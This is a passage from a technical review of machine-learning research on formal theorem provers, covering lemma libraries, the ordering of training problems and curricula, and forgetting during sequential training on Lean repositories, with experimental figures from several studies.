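DreamProver repeats this cycle five times. The library stays fixed during each proving phase, so shuffling the problems within a phase should change the results only by chance. Order matters between cycles, because lemmas from one cycle affect which theorems the next can prove and how it splits the others.

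Zhang and colleagues measured how much each part contributed, using 154 inequality problems that were not in the training set and GPT-5.3-Codex as the language model.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full DreamProver | 104 |
| Single pass instead of repeated cycles | 76 |
| Single pass, no clustering | 53 |
| No library | 55 |
| Single pass with retrieval, similar to LEGO-Prover | 61 |

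Without clustering, the library was large and full of narrow lemmas, and the prover did no better than with no library. With repeated cycles, the prover solved 28 more problems, but it also used more compute than in a single pass.

The lemmas carried over to new problems. Of the 41 lemmas in the inequality library, 35 appeared in test proofs, and 71 of the 104 proofs used at least one. The number theory library was less useful, with 29 of its 75 lemmas used a total of 37 times. At most eight of those 29 can have served more than one proof, so there was little reuse in number theory by Berlot-Attwell and colleagues' stricter definition. In combinatorics, at most four lemmas can have served more than one proof.

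Many of the lemmas are famous results, such as the Schur and Nesbitt inequalities and the fact that there are infinitely many primes. These were probably in the language model's own training data, so different training orders could produce similar libraries.

### Does DreamProver answer the compute objection?

DreamProver's results answer part of the objection. Its main rival, Hilbert, also splits theorems into smaller ones but doesn't keep a library from one problem to the next. With the same language model, Hilbert solved 89 of the inequality problems. DreamProver produced less output per test problem, but it also had to build its library from 100 training problems. With that output included, its total is about the same as Hilbert's for inequalities and slightly lower for number theory. For combinatorics, where the training output is spread over only 43 test problems, the total is over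 40% higher. Hilbert also differs from DreamProver in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the library.

The baseline in Berlot-Attwell and colleagues' objection was simpler repeated prompting, and DreamProver's advantage over it is harder to judge. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex for a proof 32 times per problem, it solved 56 inequality problems, while DreamProver solved 104. DreamProver's test phase alone used about twice as much output, but doubling the number of attempts seems unlikely to close that gap. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, repeated prompting solved 92 problems and DreamProver solved 110, again with about twice the output. More attempts might close much of this smaller gap.

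A direct test would give the version without a library as much compute as DreamProver spends building and using its library. The published token counts don't cover the cut-down versions in the table, so they don't establish whether the difference between 104 and 55 would remain with equal compute. They also leave out input tokens, which increase when every prompt includes a library and which Berlot-Attwell and colleagues included in their cost estimates. DreamProver is good evidence that a prover can learn lemmas that transfer, but weaker evidence that building a library is the best use of the compute.

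### Five libraries from the same axioms

Gromov and Evdokimov studied how a library grows without any theorems to practise on. Their program starts from three axioms of propositional logic and repeatedly combines statements to derive new ones. After at most 90 seconds of processor time, a fixed rule picks the most reusable results, favouring statements that appear in many of the proofs found so far or could supply a premise in many of them. The first run derived 17,202 statements and kept ten.

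They ran the program five times and tested each library on proofs not used to build it. Thirty of these proofs came from a catalogue of combinators, small functions whose types can be read as laws of logic, and 475 came from an archive of computer-generated proofs. The table shows how many steps each library saved, out of 412 in the combinator proofs and 10,898 in the archive proofs.

| Run | Lemmas kept | Steps saved, combinator proofs | Steps saved, archive proofs |
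|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 1,180 |
| 2 | 13 | 121 | 1,305 |
| 3 | 14 | 132 | 856 |
| 4 | 23 | 130 | 1,308 |
| 5 | 18 | 141 | 1,636 |

One lemma that appeared in all five libraries was

(D → (A → (B → C))) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

This lemma is one of the axioms with an extra assumption, D, placed in front of both halves. Used alone, it shortened 26 of the 30 combinator proofs and saved 52 steps, more than half of what the first run's full library saved. Gromov and Evdokimov ran this check after seeing the main results. The law that every statement implies itself, A → A, also appeared in all five libraries.

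The recurrence of these two lemmas is weak evidence that different search paths lead to the same deeper lemmas. The runs used the same axioms, inference rule, time limit and selection rule, and differed only in the random seed, which affects which statements the program combines and when. Both lemmas are also just two inferences from the axioms, so almost any search would find them early. SGCD, the generator from the previous section, explores proofs differently and also kept the longer lemma.

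The rest of the libraries varied considerably. The largest had more than twice as many lemmas as the smallest, and the savings on the combinator proofs ranged from 90 to 141 steps. The third library was the second best on those proofs and the worst on the archive, so chance differences in the search were enough to change which proofs a library was good for. These figures measure how much the lemmas shorten existing proofs, not which theorems a prover can prove.

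In a separate experiment, Gromov and Evdokimov tested whether it helps to choose lemmas based on a run's history. They grew 16 libraries from a larger starting collection and added 12 lemmas to each. One version chose the 12 according to that run's history, and another used the same 12 every time. After 60 more seconds of search, the tailored libraries had reached an average of 1.66 additional theorems from a test set of 963, and the fixed ones 1.59. The difference was far from statistically significant, but with so few theorems reached, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

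### The missing test of theorem order

No study appears to have shuffled the order of a prover's training theorems, built a library from each order and compared the results. Gromov and Evdokimov's five runs were similar in design but used no training theorems.

The nearest test of task order uses problems outside formal mathematics. Xu, Sordoni and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library*, built EvoLib, which stores solutions to subproblems and written lessons about common mistakes. It works on mathematical reasoning, programming and multi-step agent tasks, and the language model's parameters never change. EvoLib gives each entry a weight that depends partly on how much it helps with later tasks:

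F = log(average score with the entry) − log(average score without it)

If attempts that had the entry in their prompt scored 0.6 on average and the others scored 0.4, F would be about 0.41. The system updates F as it works, so a better entry added late can end up with a higher F than an earlier one. It also merges similar entries. Both features should make the order of tasks matter less. Xu and colleagues report that EvoLib's performance was robust to task order, and that its lead over similar methods was largest when different kinds of tasks were mixed at random. However, similar scores across task orders don't show that the libraries had similar contents.

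A test with formal theorems would need to try several orders and run each one several times. Otherwise, chance variation like that among Gromov and Evdokimov's five libraries could look like an effect of order.

None of these experiments measured a verifier. EvoLib's lessons about common mistakes most resemble what a verifier might store, but EvoLib relies on the model's own estimates of whether its solutions are right. Libraries without a proof checker can accumulate false entries. TroVE, another Python-writing system that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined, stored a function called `is_cube` that checks whether x³ equals x, which is true only of −1, 0 and 1. Isabelle or Lean would reject a false lemma before it entered a prover's library. A verifier that stored a mistaken rule for spotting errors could keep applying it to every later proof.

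## Ordering the problems a prover practises on

Training a prover on its own proofs changes its parameters, so what it learns from one problem can apply to other problems even without a library. The choice and order of practice problems can therefore affect which theorems it later proves.

### Problems at the edge of a prover's ability

A prover that learns from its own successes gains nothing from a problem it never solves, and little from one it always solves. Under one common form of reinforcement learning, it gains nothing from either. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt scores 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if not. The training program then subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts score 0.75 and the failed ones −0.25. Training makes the successful proofs more likely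 and the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score becomes 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All eight succeed with probability p^8 and all eight fail with probability (1 − p)^8, so the chance of a mix is

1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

At p = 0.01, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.99^8, or about 92%, so the chance of a mix of successes and failures is about 8%. At p = 0.5, the chance of a mix is over 99%.

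| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of a mix | Chance of one to five successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% | 85% |
| 90% | 57% | 4% |
| 99% | 8% | under 0.01% |

The last column is for a stricter filter, which Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used to train a prover in *Pythagoras-Prover*. This filter also drops problems that the prover solves six or seven times out of eight, so the prover practises more on harder problems.

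Practising on easier problems first could therefore matter. If it raises the chance of solving a hard problem from 1% to 10%, the hard problem becomes useful about seven times as often. Making more attempts is an alternative. At a 1% chance of success, 69 attempts give an even chance of solving the problem at least once, but no practical number of attempts will help if the chance is one in a trillion.

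The same arithmetic applies to verifiers that train on groups of responses. A prover is very unlikely to get a proof past Lean by guessing, but a verifier that only answers "correct" or "incorrect" can guess right half the time. Eight such guesses include both right and wrong answers 99% of the time, so a filter for mixed results would keep proofs on which the verifier is only guessing. Scoring each step, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did, should make lucky guesses rarer. This is inferred from the formula, not measured.

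### Learning algebra from random exercises

In *Peano*, Poesia and Goodman (2022) studied how a prover gets from easy problems to hard ones in a very small area of mathematics. They took exercises from five algebra sections of Khan Academy, a free teaching website, and wrote them in a formal language called Peano. The first two sections cover evaluating expressions, such as 10 × (5 − 2), and simplifying them, such as (10 + x) − 5. The next two cover equations that take one operation to solve, such as x + 5 = 8, and the last covers equations that take two, such as 3x − 1 = 2. A program turned the exercises into templates and filled in random numbers.

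Peano's steps are much smaller than a student's. To solve x + 5 = 8, the system subtracts 5 from both sides, regroups (x + 5) − 5 as x + (5 − 5), works out that 5 − 5 is 0, and so on. At each step it picks a basic rule and then one of the results the rule can produce. The number of options is always finite, but it grows as the solution gets longer, because the system can also apply the rules to each new result.

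The prover practised by expert iteration, attempting 500 random problems at a time and training on the solutions it found. It learned to solve everything in the first two sections, but in the other three it solved only trivial equations such as x + 0 = 10. Equations in the third section can need nine steps. Poesia and Goodman calculated that random choices would solve x + 1 = 2 with a probability of about 10^−12, so the prover had almost no successes to learn from.

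They then let the prover build tactics, which are sequences of steps that it can use as a single step. After each batch, a program looked at every run of two or more consecutive steps in the solutions found so far. When two runs used the same rules in the same order, the program turned them into one tactic, with inputs wherever the runs differed. It scored each tactic by

u = m × (s − 1) / a

where m is the number of runs that the tactic could replace, s is the number of steps in it and a is the number of inputs it needs. A three-step tactic saves two steps each time, so one with two inputs that fits 20 runs scores 20 × 2 / 2 = 20. The prover added every tactic above a set score to its options and rewrote its old solutions to use them. One early tactic removes an added zero, so it turns x + 0 into x wherever that appears. Later tactics can call earlier ones.

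By the time the prover solved its first real one-step equations, it had 18 tactics. A solution then took three steps, which were to apply an operation to both sides, simplify the left side and simplify the right side. The chance of finding such a solution at random rose from about 10^−12 to 1.28 × 10^−6, an increase of over a million times. Like extra lemmas, the tactics gave the prover more options at each step, but they shortened the solution enough to more than compensate. They also add only their final result to the solution, which limits the growth in options at later steps.

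With tactics, the prover eventually solved every problem in all five sections, still practising on them in random order. Nobody had to arrange the problems from easy to hard, because the random mix always included some it could solve.

### An order recovered from the prover's solutions

Poesia and Goodman then used the finished tactics to order the problems. For each problem, they listed every tactic in the prover's solution and any tactics that those call. One problem comes before another if its list is a proper subset of the other's. For example, a problem that needs only tactic A comes before one that needs A and B. A problem that needs only C has no fixed position relative to either, so many complete orders fit the rule.

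They sampled 100 of these orders and compared them with Khan Academy's by counting inversions, which are pairs of problems whose sections appear in the wrong order. The sampled orders had significantly fewer inversions than random ones, although the prover had never seen Khan Academy's order. They did not match it exactly. For example, x + 0 = 2 is in Khan Academy's third section, but it can come at the start because it needs no tactics. Khan Academy also has to group exercises by the ideas that a lesson explains, which isn't necessary for a prover that only attempts problems.

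A second prover then started from scratch with one of these orders, split into three blocks. It practised on the first block until it solved 90% of the problems it attempted, then on the first two blocks until it reached 90% again, and then on all three. It also built its own tactics. It learned faster than the first prover and mastered the two-step equations significantly earlier. Poesia and Goodman suggest that the first prover wasted time on problems that were too hard or too easy, and that grouping related problems gave the second more examples of each useful pattern at once.

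Both provers eventually solved every problem, so the order affected only how fast they learned. Tactics had a larger effect, since the prover without them never got past trivial equations. If training had stopped early, the faster prover would have been ahead. Poesia and Goodman expect a bigger advantage in larger domains, where a prover can solve a smaller share of the problems at any time, but five sections of beginners' algebra are too small a domain to test this.

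The comparison also changed more than the order of the problems. The second prover's blocks contained only problems that the first had solved, and the 90% rule gave the second prover extra practice on the first block. A fairer control would have split the same problems into three blocks at random and used the same rule. Finding the order also took a lot of work, since the first prover had to solve the problems before anyone could arrange them.

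### Graded problems and backward starts

Programs that learn chess or Go by playing against themselves always face an opponent of their own strength, but a theorem prover has no such opponent. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* proposed replacing the opponent with a large set of statements of varied difficulty, without proofs. One such set was the 5,600 artificial inequalities described earlier, which a generator made by combining well-known inequalities. A problem's level reflects how deeply it nests the well-known inequalities. The developers supplied proofs for 100 separate easy inequalities to get the prover started.

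In each round, the prover attempted all 5,600 problems once, in no set order, and the developers retrained the original model on all the proofs found so far. Any progression from easy to hard came from the prover's growing ability. This curriculum differs from Peano's three blocks because problems are selected after the prover attempts them. It wastes attempts on problems the prover has no chance of solving, but it needs no estimate of difficulty.

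The developers also formalised 327 exercises, most of them from textbooks for mathematics competitions, and the prover eventually solved 100. Adding these exercises and the inequalities to its practice raised its score on the validation half of miniF2F, the set of competition-style problems, from 44.1% to 47.3% with 64 attempts per problem. Its score on held-out theorems from Lean's library fell from 75.8% to 75.3%. The gain on competition problems came from the choice of practice problems and the amount of practice.

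A prover can also practise on easier versions of one problem by starting partway through its proof. *Towards Finding Longer Proofs* (Zombori, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2019) describes FLoP, a prover trained this way. If FLoP has a proof of a problem, it replays all but the last step and has to finish the proof. Once it succeeds often enough across its training problems, it has to supply the last two steps, then three, and so on back to the beginning. If it has no proof, it explores from the beginning until it finds one, then starts the same practice with that proof.

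The problems were sums and products in a system that builds every number by repeatedly adding 1 to 0, so even simple facts have very long proofs. For example, proving that ((8 + 5) × 8) × 5 = 520 takes over 16,000 steps. After training on just one proof, that 1 × 1 = 1, FLoP solved all 1,800 test problems that involved a single addition or multiplication.

Zombori and colleagues also trained FLoP without giving it any proofs. They used the same training problems to compare backward starts with exploration from the beginning only. The table shows the average share of test problems solved by five models of each kind.

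| Test problems | Exploration only | Backward starts |
|---|---|---|
| One operation, such as 5 × 12 = 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Three operations on one side | 46% | 75% |
| Three operations on each side | 47% | 3% |

Backward starts helped the prover in the middle row but severely hurt its performance in the last, because it became too good at finding short proofs of its training problems. For example, a general way to prove (1 + 1) + (2 × 2) = (0 + 2) + 4 is to calculate both sides and see that they match. A shorter proof shows that 1 + 1 = 0 + 2 and that 2 × 2 = 4, which works only because the two sides happen to line up. After inspecting the proofs by hand, Zombori and colleagues concluded that the prover trained with backward starts had found such shortcuts more efficiently and overfitted to them. All of these proofs were valid, so a proof checker could not have prevented the problem.

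This comparison is better controlled than Peano's, and it shows that a schedule can change what a prover can prove as well as how fast it learns. But the schedule set the starting point within each problem, not the order of the problems. It also gave the last steps of each proof more practice than the first. The domain was again tiny, and E, one of the provers from the lemma experiments, solved every test problem using one of its built-in settings and no learning.

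Zombori and colleagues considered ordering the problems themselves from simple to complex. They pointed out that this means guessing how hard a problem is before knowing its proof.

### How recent provers pick problems

Several recent provers avoid that guess by using their own success rates to measure difficulty. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover that solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its developers first used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing many versions of each and about 80 million in total. A mistranslated problem is still useful because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove the resulting Lean statement.

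A program called the matchmaker decides which problem AlphaProof attempts next, based on the results of recent attempts. Hubert and colleagues give the weights it uses:

| Recent results | Weight |
|---|---|
| New, tried only a few times, or solved in some attempts but not others | 1.0 |
| Still unsolved after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

Suppose the pool has 1,000 problems with mixed results, 10,000 unsolved problems and a million that AlphaProof has mastered. Each group has a total weight of 1,000. If the matchmaker picks problems in proportion to their weights, each group gets a third of the attempts, although the mastered problems make up almost 99% of the pool.

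The matchmaker also gives harder problems a longer search. The first attempt gets 250 simulations, which are steps in exploring possible proofs. Each recent failure multiplies that number by 1.17, up to a limit of 16,000 simulations, so an attempt after eight recent failures gets about 880. AlphaProof's network learns only from the proofs and disproofs it finds, so a longer search can let it learn from a problem that would otherwise contribute nothing.

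For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof uses a language model to write hundreds of thousands of variants, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. It then trains on the variants and the original problem together, with the matchmaker choosing among them. On a set of past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips. With practice on variants, it solved 53.9% using the equivalent of 50 days on one chip per problem, and 58.3% using 500 days. Fifty days is a hundred times as much computation as 12 hours, so the gain of about 10 points can't all be credited to the choice of practice problems. Increasing the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, without any variants, had also added about 10 points.

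A program that invents theorems for a prover may drift towards artificially complicated ones. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) try to correct this tendency by rewarding variety.

David Ma, Kaijing Ma and colleagues (2026) use a similar filter in *OProver*. Their prover, OProver, gets error messages from Lean after a failed proof and can revise it several times. In each round of training, the reinforcement learning uses only theorems that the prover solves in some attempts but not others. The group's average includes both original proofs and revisions, so an attempt that fails twice and then succeeds adds two failures and a success. A hard theorem can therefore be useful even when the first proof almost never works.

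The smaller of two OProver models solved 79.5% of the miniF2F test problems before these rounds, and 86.2%, 87.0% and 91.8% after the first, second and third. Each round also brought more training, new examples of repairs and more verified proofs for OProver to consult. The experiments that remove parts of the system test only Lean's feedback and the retrieved proofs, so the benefit of choosing theorems by success rate is unmeasured.

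Leang and colleagues combine a filter with a fixed order. They sorted about 800,000 Lean-checked examples into three levels and fine-tuned their model on the easy ones, then the medium ones, then the hard ones. The hard level comes from competition problems. For the easy level, they had language models simplify problems that existing tools had failed to formalise or prove, targeting the cause of the failure. These levels reflect what was difficult for other systems, which may not be what is difficult for the model being trained. *LeanDojo-v2* (2026) also fixes the order in advance, sorting whole Lean projects by how many theorems with short proofs they contain.

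After this fine-tuning, Leang and colleagues had the model attempt hard problems eight times each and kept the problems it solved one to five times for reinforcement learning, which produced only modest gains. They suggest that the model had already learned most of what it could, because its fine-tuning examples were all verified and ordered by difficulty. But we can't tell from these later gains how much the verification and the ordering each contributed.

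They then generated variants of their training problems, much as AlphaProof does, and had the model write one proof for each. To save computation, they trained the model on these proofs without first checking them in Lean. In a sample of 2,000, 87.8% were valid, so roughly one in eight of the new examples contained a faulty proof.

The effect of order is hard to isolate in a system like AlphaProof. Replacing the matchmaker with random selection would change which problems the prover practises on and how often, as well as when. Researchers could instead record the problems the matchmaker chose and give them to a new prover in shuffled order. But the new prover's training examples would still differ, because it writes its own proofs and would fail on hard problems that came up too early.

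Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples allows a cleaner test of training order, because every example already has its answer. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) does this with a model that translates mathematics from ordinary language into Lean. One copy of the model trains on 74,700 examples grouped into ten levels of difficulty, one level at a time, and another trains on the same examples in shuffled order. The same design would work for a verifier if its training labels stayed fixed.

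## Training on one mathematical library after another

Lean users keep starting new projects, so the developers of a prover can't gather all its training material in advance. When a new project appears, they can retrain the model on everything, which takes a lot of compute, or continue training it on the new project alone. The second option takes less compute, but it can make the model forget older material because it changes the parameters the model uses for that material.

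### Forgetting and backward transfer

A training step on new material can help or harm old skills. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, describe the effect using two directions. Let g_old be the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most improve the model on an old task, and let g_new be the same for a new task. A step of size η along g_new changes the score on the old task by about

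η × (g_old · g_new)

The dot product is positive if the two directions broadly agree and negative if they conflict. Luo and colleagues measured these directions while training a small language model on ten kinds of algorithmic puzzle, one after another. The directions agreed for 82.2% of task pairs.

Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks, and it can be positive or negative. For a Lean project, researchers usually measure it as the model's final score on the project minus its score just after training on that project. Forgetting is the drop from the model's best earlier score to its final one. A model can show positive backward transfer and forgetting on the same project. For example, if it scores 60 just after training on the project, rises to 66 during later training and ends at 63, backward transfer is +3 and forgetting is 3.

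Sequential training has to balance stability, the ability to retain earlier learning, with plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. Improving one often worsens the other. Across five sequences of tasks, Luo and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its previous version. Compared with plain sequential training, this added 5.4 points to the final average score through better backward transfer but removed 5.0 through weaker learning of new tasks. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that training on one domain can limit how much a model then improves on the next.

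### How LeanAgent orders its training

Kumarappan, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) built LeanAgent, a prover that trains on one Lean repository (the code of one project) after another. LeanAgent first extracts the theorems and their proofs, then gives each theorem a difficulty of e^S, where S is the number of steps in its proof. A theorem with a two-step proof scores about 7, and one with a ten-step proof scores about 22,000.

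LeanAgent then divides the theorems into easy, medium and hard at the 33rd and 67th percentiles. Using S instead of e^S would give the same three groups, because the cut-offs depend only on how the theorems rank and e^S rises whenever S does. *LeanDojo-v2*, a public toolkit that now includes LeanAgent's training method, uses the number of steps. Both measures are rough, because a long proof may be routine and a short one may depend on an obscure lemma.

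Next, LeanAgent sorts the repositories by how many easy theorems they contain, starting with the most. This rule favours large repositories as well as easy ones. For example, a repository where 500 of 2,000 theorems are easy comes before one where 90 of 100 are easy.

In LeanAgent, only the retriever learns from this sequence. The retriever is a model that picks facts from the library that look useful for the current step of a proof. It trains for one epoch, or one pass through the data, on each repository, which limits how far each repository can move the parameters from their earlier values. A second model uses the retrieved facts to suggest the next command, and LeanAgent searches possible sequences of commands for a complete proof.

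LeanAgent tries to prove theorems that people have stated but not formally proved. Lean lets a user write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean then gives a warning but still lets other proofs cite the statement. LeanAgent proved 155 of these theorems in 23 repositories.

Some of LeanAgent's proofs relied on placeholder statements, which people write to stand in for theorems they haven't properly stated yet. If a placeholder is false, such as 0 = 1, every other statement follows from it. Lean accepts the steps of a proof that cites the placeholder but records that the proof depends on `sorry`. Such a proof doesn't establish the theorem, so evaluators need to check for this dependence before counting it as a success.

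### Difficulty order against popularity order

Kumarappan and colleagues trained two versions of the retriever on 14 repositories, one repository at a time and with the same method. One version followed the difficulty order and the other took the repositories in order of popularity. They scored each version by recall, the share of the facts needed for a proof step that appear among the retriever's top ten suggestions.

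| Measure | Difficulty order | Popularity order |
|---|---|---|
| Average forgetting | 0.85 | 6.53 |
| Backward transfer | 1.21 | 0.51 |

The difference in forgetting is large, and since both orders used the same training method, it comes from either the order or chance. But Kumarappan and colleagues give one result for each order, with no spread across random seeds. They also compare only two of the about 87 billion possible orders of the 14 repositories. Popularity order might have done badly for a reason unrelated to difficulty, such as an unusual repository near the end.

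They also tried merging each new repository with all the earlier ones and training on the combined data. Every setup with merged data lost recall on the validation data over time, even though the training data still included the old examples. Part of the loss may reflect a harder test, since a larger collection gives the retriever more facts to choose from. The merged runs did not reproduce the low forgetting seen when training on repositories separately in order of difficulty.

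### Does better retrieval lead to more proofs?

The comparison of training orders measured retrieval, so it doesn't show that difficulty order helps LeanAgent prove more theorems. A proof search can fail because the retriever doesn't suggest a key lemma, or because the second model doesn't use a suggested lemma well.

Kumarappan and colleagues counted proofs when they compared LeanAgent with other training methods. One test used 29 unproved theorems from *Mathematics in Lean*, a textbook with exercises.

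| Version | Theorems proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, not trained on the new repositories | 14 | 48.3% |
| Trained on all repositories at once | 16 | 55.2% |
| LeanAgent, first round of attempts | 14 | 48.3% |
| LeanAgent, both rounds | 21 | 72.4% |

LeanAgent's lead comes entirely from its second round. In the first round, it proved no more theorems than the starting model and two fewer than the version trained on everything at once. Later training may have improved the retriever by the second round, but the extra attempts may also have helped. A fairer test would give every version two rounds.

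The sample is also small. Even if LeanAgent proved all 16 theorems that the jointly trained version proved, plus five more, two equally good versions would split those five theorems five to nothing, in either direction, about 6% of the time. None of these versions used popularity order, so even a clear win for LeanAgent would not show that its order was responsible.

### Why recent examples can leave a stronger trace

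Order can affect what a model retains even when no example is harder than another. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) tested fully trained language models on their own training data, batch by batch, in the original training order. The resulting training re-evaluation curve shows the model's prediction error on each batch. The curve dips, often reaching its lowest point before the end of training. Since all the batches came from the same mix of text, the dip indicates that the model retained some batches better than others.

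Much of this pattern comes from AdamW, the most common optimiser, which is the procedure that turns each batch into a change in the parameters. At every step, AdamW shrinks the existing parameters slightly and adds a new update. The final parameters are therefore a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update i has the weight

c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_(i+1) λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

Here η_i is the learning rate at step i, λ sets the amount of shrinkage and T is the last step. If ηλ stays at 0.001, each update loses 0.1% of its remaining weight at every later step, so about 37% is left after 1,000 steps and 5% after 3,000. A constant learning rate therefore favours recent data. But most developers lower the rate towards the end of training, which makes the last updates small from the start. The batches with the most weight at the end of training can then come from somewhat earlier.

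These weights alone overstate the influence of early batches. An early update may no longer suit the model after the other parameters have changed. Bergsma and colleagues therefore predict the shape of the curve with

1 − √c(t) × t^m

where t is the fraction of training completed, c(t) is the weight from the previous formula, rescaled, and m is an exponent that they estimated from small models. The predicted and measured curves had a correlation of about 0.98 for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters.

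They also tested whether the curve shows where to put useful data. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models on the same material but moved five billion tokens of code-heavy text to a different tenth of the run, so the ten models differed only in the order of their training data. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Under every schedule, the model that saw this text where the curve was lowest did best on new code-heavy text. One schedule cut the learning rate by 99% after 70% of training, and under that schedule the best place for the text was before the cut.

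Timing also mattered when they continued training a finished model. They trained a model with 3.9 billion parameters on another 18 billion tokens, including 1.3 billion from a mix with extra mathematics. At all three learning rates they tried, placing that mix halfway through worked better than placing it at the end. At the highest rate, though, both versions did worse on mathematical text than the original model.

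None of these models was a prover or a verifier, but a similar effect could complicate LeanAgent's comparison. The two orders ended with different repositories, and the model had the least time to forget the last ones. Testing several orders, with each repository early in some and late in others, would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of recency.

### New textbooks and old skills

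Later work shows that training on new mathematics can make a prover worse even at the subject it is being taught. In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) tried to teach optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best value of a function, to a prover trained mainly for Olympiad problems. They trained it on formal versions of two textbooks, with about 43,000 proof steps in total, and its success rate on a set of 400 optimisation problems fell.

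Li and colleagues blame a mismatch in style. The prover learned to suggest steps that resembled the textbooks and were valid, but often led nowhere. Take the goal of proving that

Σ (u log(u/v) − u + v) ≥ 0

for positive numbers u and v. A prover can split off Σ v, which is plainly positive. But what remains may be negative. If there is one term and u = v = 1, for example, the remainder is −1. The split is a valid step, yet it leaves the prover with a goal that it can't prove.

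Expert iteration, which trained the prover on proofs in its own style, produced better results. The training used theorems from Lean's library, material from the textbooks and nearly 7,000 exercises. With 32 attempts per problem, the trained prover solved 50.0% of the optimisation problems, up from 32.0% for the original. Training it to prefer productive steps over valid dead ends raised this to 55.25%. The final prover matched the original on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, and it solved 49 problems instead of 42 on ProofNet, a test of undergraduate mathematics. The successful method also used much more data, so the improvement can't all come from matching the prover's style.

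A skill that seems lost may also be recoverable. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, studied Goedel-Prover-V2, a general model that its developers had fine-tuned on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. On a test of calling software tools, the model scored 89.4% before this fine-tuning and 4.6% after it. Chung and colleagues then trained the prover on 100 examples of searching Lean's library, repeated 128 times. Its score rose to 83.8%, although the test used different tools and a different format from the training examples. So few examples could hardly have taught the skill from scratch, which suggests that the earlier fine-tuning had suppressed it.

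The recovery was incomplete, and testing only the recovered skill would have missed two problems. The prover now called tools when none was relevant, and chose correctly in only 21.7% of such cases, compared with 80.0% for the general model. All 100 training examples involved using a tool, so none showed when not to use one. When Chung and colleagues gave the same training to a later version of the prover, its score on miniF2F also fell, from 87.7% to 83.2%.

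### What sequential training loses besides old skills

Several studies report that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) attributes this partly to the data. In supervised fine-tuning, old examples disappear unless someone adds them back, whereas in reinforcement learning the model trains on answers it writes itself. However, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found catastrophic forgetting with reinforcement learning on a sequence of reasoning tasks that combine text and images.

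Low forgetting doesn't guarantee a good final model. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning, training on later tasks lowered scores on earlier ones by an average of only 2.47 points, but the final models reached 88% of the performance of models trained on all the tasks together. The rest of the gap came from how well the models learned each new task and how well earlier training had prepared them for it.

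Mixing in old problems and having the current model answer them again narrowed the gap. On the algorithmic puzzles, this raised the final score from 49.9% to 63.3%, close to the 65.3% from joint training. Reusing answers from an earlier version of the model gave only 47.5%. Averaged over all five sequences, re-answering old problems slightly worsened backward transfer, and its gains came from better learning of new tasks. A low forgetting score for LeanAgent is therefore not enough to show that one order is better overall.

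Other experiments have compared more orders than LeanAgent's two. *When Domains Interact* (2026) tried all six orders of mathematics, science and puzzles, and found that putting mathematics before science consistently worked better than the reverse. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model on six social-reasoning tasks. An order based on how much each task had helped the others scored 0.627 on average, a random order 0.584 and an order chosen to transfer badly 0.562. But the best order for one model may not be the best for another. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) argues that the best order depends on the model's behaviour and changes as the model learns.

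The evidence closest to the case of a verifier comes from preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two responses. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained a model first to prefer harmless responses and then to prefer helpful ones. The second stage reduced the margin by which the model favoured harmless responses from 0.925 to 0.707, a loss of about 24%. The first stage had also affected its preference for helpful responses, since it picked the more helpful response only 38.1% of the time before the second stage and 57.8% after it. A verifier might similarly lose some of its ability to spot the kinds of error it learned earlier, but these experiments did not test whether a model could find a faulty step in a proof.

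## Tests of easy-to-hard order against random order

LeanAgent starts with projects that contain many easy theorems, and many other training schedules also put easy material first. The idea dates back to at least 1993, when Jeffrey Elman wrote about "the importance of starting small" in training neural networks. In 2009, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues presented the method under the name curriculum learning. They proposed that a meaningful order, such as easy to hard, could make training more efficient and help a model do better on examples it had never seen.

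One argument for easy-to-hard order is that people often learn this way and hard problems often contain easier ones. Suppose Joshua has 15 metres of rope, receives 14 more, and then has 5 more than Alex. To find Alex's amount, you first work out that Joshua has 29 metres, then subtract 5. A model that can already do the first step only has to learn the second. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* and point out that the argument also works in reverse, since a model that can solve the whole problem only has to break it down to solve the smaller one. The argument also doesn't explain why a random mix, which includes easy problems from the start, should be worse.

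### Deduction problems with exact levels

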